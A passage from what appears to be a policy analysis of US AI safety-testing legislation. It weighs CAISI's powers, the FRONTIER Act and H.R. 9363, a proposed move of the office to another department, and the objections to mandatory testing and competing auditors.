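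Mandatory access would not have prevented the ban on Fable either, because the government had already tested the model. The officials had no published standard for acting on the results. The FRONTIER Act would supply one by letting the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. Lutnick would have had trouble meeting that standard with a jailbreak that, according to Anthropic, let Fable do only what weaker models could already do.

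No American law could have given UK AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1. A British law might also have failed, because Anthropic offered the model only to selected American organisations, so there was no British launch to delay.

### A different home department

Transformer's sources said that some members of the House have considered moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to Energy, Defense or State. They worry that Commerce's main task, promoting economic growth, could conflict with finding faults in the products of successful American companies. The Energy Department is the best candidate because it already has national security laboratories and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing.

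None of these moves would have stopped the main events of 2025 and 2026. Like the Commerce secretary, the Energy secretary serves the president and can rewrite an office's duties. CISA, which is in Homeland Security and has its own statute, still lost a third of its staff. A move within the Commerce Department would change even less, because Lutnick would remain in charge.

Moving CAISI would itself also be disruptive. Evaluators might need new clearances and contracts, and companies might want to renegotiate their agreements. The best reason to move the office is to give it better facilities and easier access to secrets, but the move would not make it more independent.

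### Objections to stronger protection

Mandatory testing can slow the release of useful models. A full review with its extension under the American AI Security Act would take 60 days, which is longer than a leading model usually stays ahead of its competitors. This objection is weak against H.R. 9363, because every test under that bill is voluntary.

Laws also become outdated quickly in a field that changes this fast. The FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as Biden's 2023 order, although developers can now build equally capable models with less computing power. H.R. 9363 handles this better because it lets the office define covered systems and update the definition. Its five-year expiry would make Congress review the whole arrangement, but would leave the office without a statute if Congress didn't act in time.

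Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, argues that licensing several competing auditors solves the same problem, because auditors can improve their methods without a new law and the government can revoke the licence of any auditor whose work fails. But companies would choose their auditors, so a developer with a strict one could switch to a more lenient competitor the following year. The government might not find out which auditors were too lenient until a model had caused harm.

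An independent office could also lose access to classified information. CAISI needs the intelligence agencies to tell it how foreign attackers work. H.R. 9363 requires CAISI to consult these agencies but does not require them to help. If CAISI could publish freely, the NSA would probably share less with it. A duty to publish would therefore work best if it covered only CAISI's own unclassified tests.

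Some of the support for a stronger CAISI comes from the companies it tests. The Associated Press reported that by August 2026 OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the office more money and support. OpenAI may want competent testing, but it also has reason to prefer CAISI to the alternatives. CAISI cannot fine a company or delay a release, and H.R. 9363 would bar governments from regulating a company based on what it told the office. A single well-funded office would also be easier to deal with than several agencies making separate demands, which OpenAI faced before it released GPT-5.6.

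CAISI plainly needs more money for the work it already has, so OpenAI can be right about the budget despite its interest. But Congress should be more cautious when a developer comments on the office's powers. A company that wants CAISI to have $100 million but no right to demand a model is asking for a better-equipped tester while keeping its own ability to refuse testing.
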